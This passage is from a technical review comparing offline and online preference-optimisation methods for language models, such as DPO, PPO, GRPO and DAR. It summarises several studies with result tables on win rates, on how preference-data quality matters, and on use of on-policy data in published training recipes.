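Differences among online methods were larger in a later comparison. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, trained Qwen2-7B on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the annotator and GPT-4 Turbo to judge the results on 1,000 test prompts. The table shows win rates against the starting model for each method's best checkpoint, averaged over three seeds.

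| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| Offline SimPO | 64.6% | 86.5% | 68.3% | 73.1% |
| Online DPO | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

DAR, the paper's own method, samples from the current policy π_t and then does supervised training on the samples. It gives each one a weight of

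(π_0(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^α × exp(advantage/β),

with a cap on very large weights. The second factor favours responses that score above average. The first holds the policy near the starting model π_0, and a smaller α lets it move further away.

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 11.3 points on summaries, 7.5 on helpfulness and 5.6 on harmlessness. These gaps are several times the standard deviations between seeds. They are much smaller than the gap in Lanchantin and colleagues' open-ended runs, but the benchmarks are too different to compare directly.

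The paper states that all the online methods beat the offline ones, but in its table PPO, an online method, scored slightly below offline DPO and almost 6 points below offline SimPO on helpfulness. Across the three tasks, DAR beat PPO by an average of 13.6 points, which is more than the 8.2-point gap between online and offline DPO. So the similar results for online DPO and GRPO don't mean that every online loss performs equally well. PPO's ranking is somewhat uncertain, though, because tuning changed its results so much in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

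### How much better offline data can help

The quality of a fixed dataset can matter as much as some of these differences between methods. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They started from the supervised checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B and collected five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts. A 27-billion-parameter reward model sorted the responses into five levels of quality. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7%.

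| Level of the response that varies | Chosen varies, rejected is the worst | Rejected varies, chosen is the best |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | not applicable | 36.5% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Best | 36.5% | not applicable |

Improving the chosen responses raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected responses moved it by at most 2.9 points. Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, showed the same pattern with smaller differences. On UltraFeedback, the scores for maths and instruction following dipped at the medium quality level, although Pan and colleagues describe the improvement from better chosen responses as universal across their benchmarks.

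Improving the chosen responses also widens the quality gap within each pair, so Pan and colleagues separated the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while holding the chosen responses constant added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

They explain this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen responses and π_l the distribution of rejected ones. If the dataset draws the two independently, the optimal policy is proportional to

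π_ref(y|x) × (π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β).

When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, this is π_w. Pan and colleagues take the formula to mean that the chosen responses set a ceiling on performance, but that doesn't follow at the usual values of β. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and the better one makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 99.97%, so the policy is much better than the chosen data. The experiments are stronger evidence than the formula that chosen responses matter.

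Pan and colleagues also kept the best chosen responses fixed and drew only the rejected ones from the current policy. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from supervised training on the chosen responses alone and the 36.5% from offline DPO with the worst responses as the rejected ones. This suggests that fresh responses from the policy are of limited use if the best of them can never be the chosen response.

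In another test, replacing 10% of the data with on-policy data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, who failed to improve offline training with responses from a strong policy. But Tang and colleagues drew both responses in each pair from the strong policy, while Pan and colleagues improved the chosen response and kept the rejected one poor. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also gained little from pairing responses from an early online checkpoint with responses from a late one. Their small model may have been less able to learn from text it would rarely write itself.

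Cleaning the data also changed DPO's results in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment. The task was to prefer safe answers, and the more helpful answer when both answers were safe. The table shows how often the trained Llama 2 7B gave a safe answer and how helpful a separate model scored its answers.

| Method and data | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
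| The same, without pairs in which both are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The rate of safe answers rose by 40 points with no change to the loss and no new responses. The last filter also removed the pairs that taught the model to be helpful. PPO still did better on both measures, so better data only narrowed the gap.

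*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison and colleagues, 2024) found that better preference data helped more than switching from DPO to PPO. Pan and colleagues cite it among studies in which DPO was more sensitive to data quality than PPO. Pan and colleagues' own experiments include no PPO or fully online runs, so they show how much offline DPO can improve but not how much of the gap would remain.

### What the comparisons control for

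No single experiment holds everything else equal. The table lists what differs between the offline and online runs in the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Loss | Source of labels | Different labelled pairs | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Same | Golden model offline, a smaller model online | More online, but equal in the shuffling test | Tuned only for offline runs |
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | DPO against PPO | Dataset labels offline, reward model online | More responses online | PPO's components tuned |
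| Lanchantin and colleagues, maths DPO | Same | Same | New responses only online | Same β, different reference |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, open-ended DPO | Same | Same | Many more online | Same β and reference |

A stronger labeller can't explain the gap in Tang and colleagues' experiments, where the offline runs had the better labels, or in Lanchantin and colleagues', where all runs had the same labeller. Better tuning of β is also unlikely to explain it, because Tang and colleagues tuned β only for offline training, and Lanchantin and colleagues used the same value throughout each set of DPO runs. A shared value can still suit one method better than another, so a full test would tune β separately for each method.

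Swamy and colleagues' summarisation runs, described in the previous section, are another close match and also showed a gap. Nguyen and colleagues ran no online training, so they could not measure how much of the gap their importance weighting removes.

Compute is the least controlled factor. Tang and colleagues deliberately compared policies at equal KL divergence, not equal compute. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for generating responses. An offline run has to generate its responses only once and can reuse them to try different settings. None of these studies shows which method would win if the offline run could use as much compute as the online run, for example on more prompts, better chosen responses or a larger model.

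### DPO in published recipes

Developers can use both methods in the same pipeline. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, applies DPO after supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The institute's Olmo 3, released in 2025, keeps the same three stages. DeepSeek, by contrast, relied on GRPO at scale to train R1 on both checkable and open-ended tasks.

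A DPO stage can use preferences on open-ended prompts and data from stronger models. Online training can then concentrate on problems for which a program provides reliable rewards. The DPO data in such recipes can also be partly on-policy. Pan and colleagues, citing the Tülu 3 report, warn that too much on-policy data can make DPO unstable, so they kept its share to 20% or less.

Semi-online training can be more efficient than fully online training because the generator's weights don't change between refreshes, so many machines can write and score responses in parallel while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to be most useful for large models, which take a lot of compute to sample from, and for agents, whose attempts at a task can take a long time to finish.
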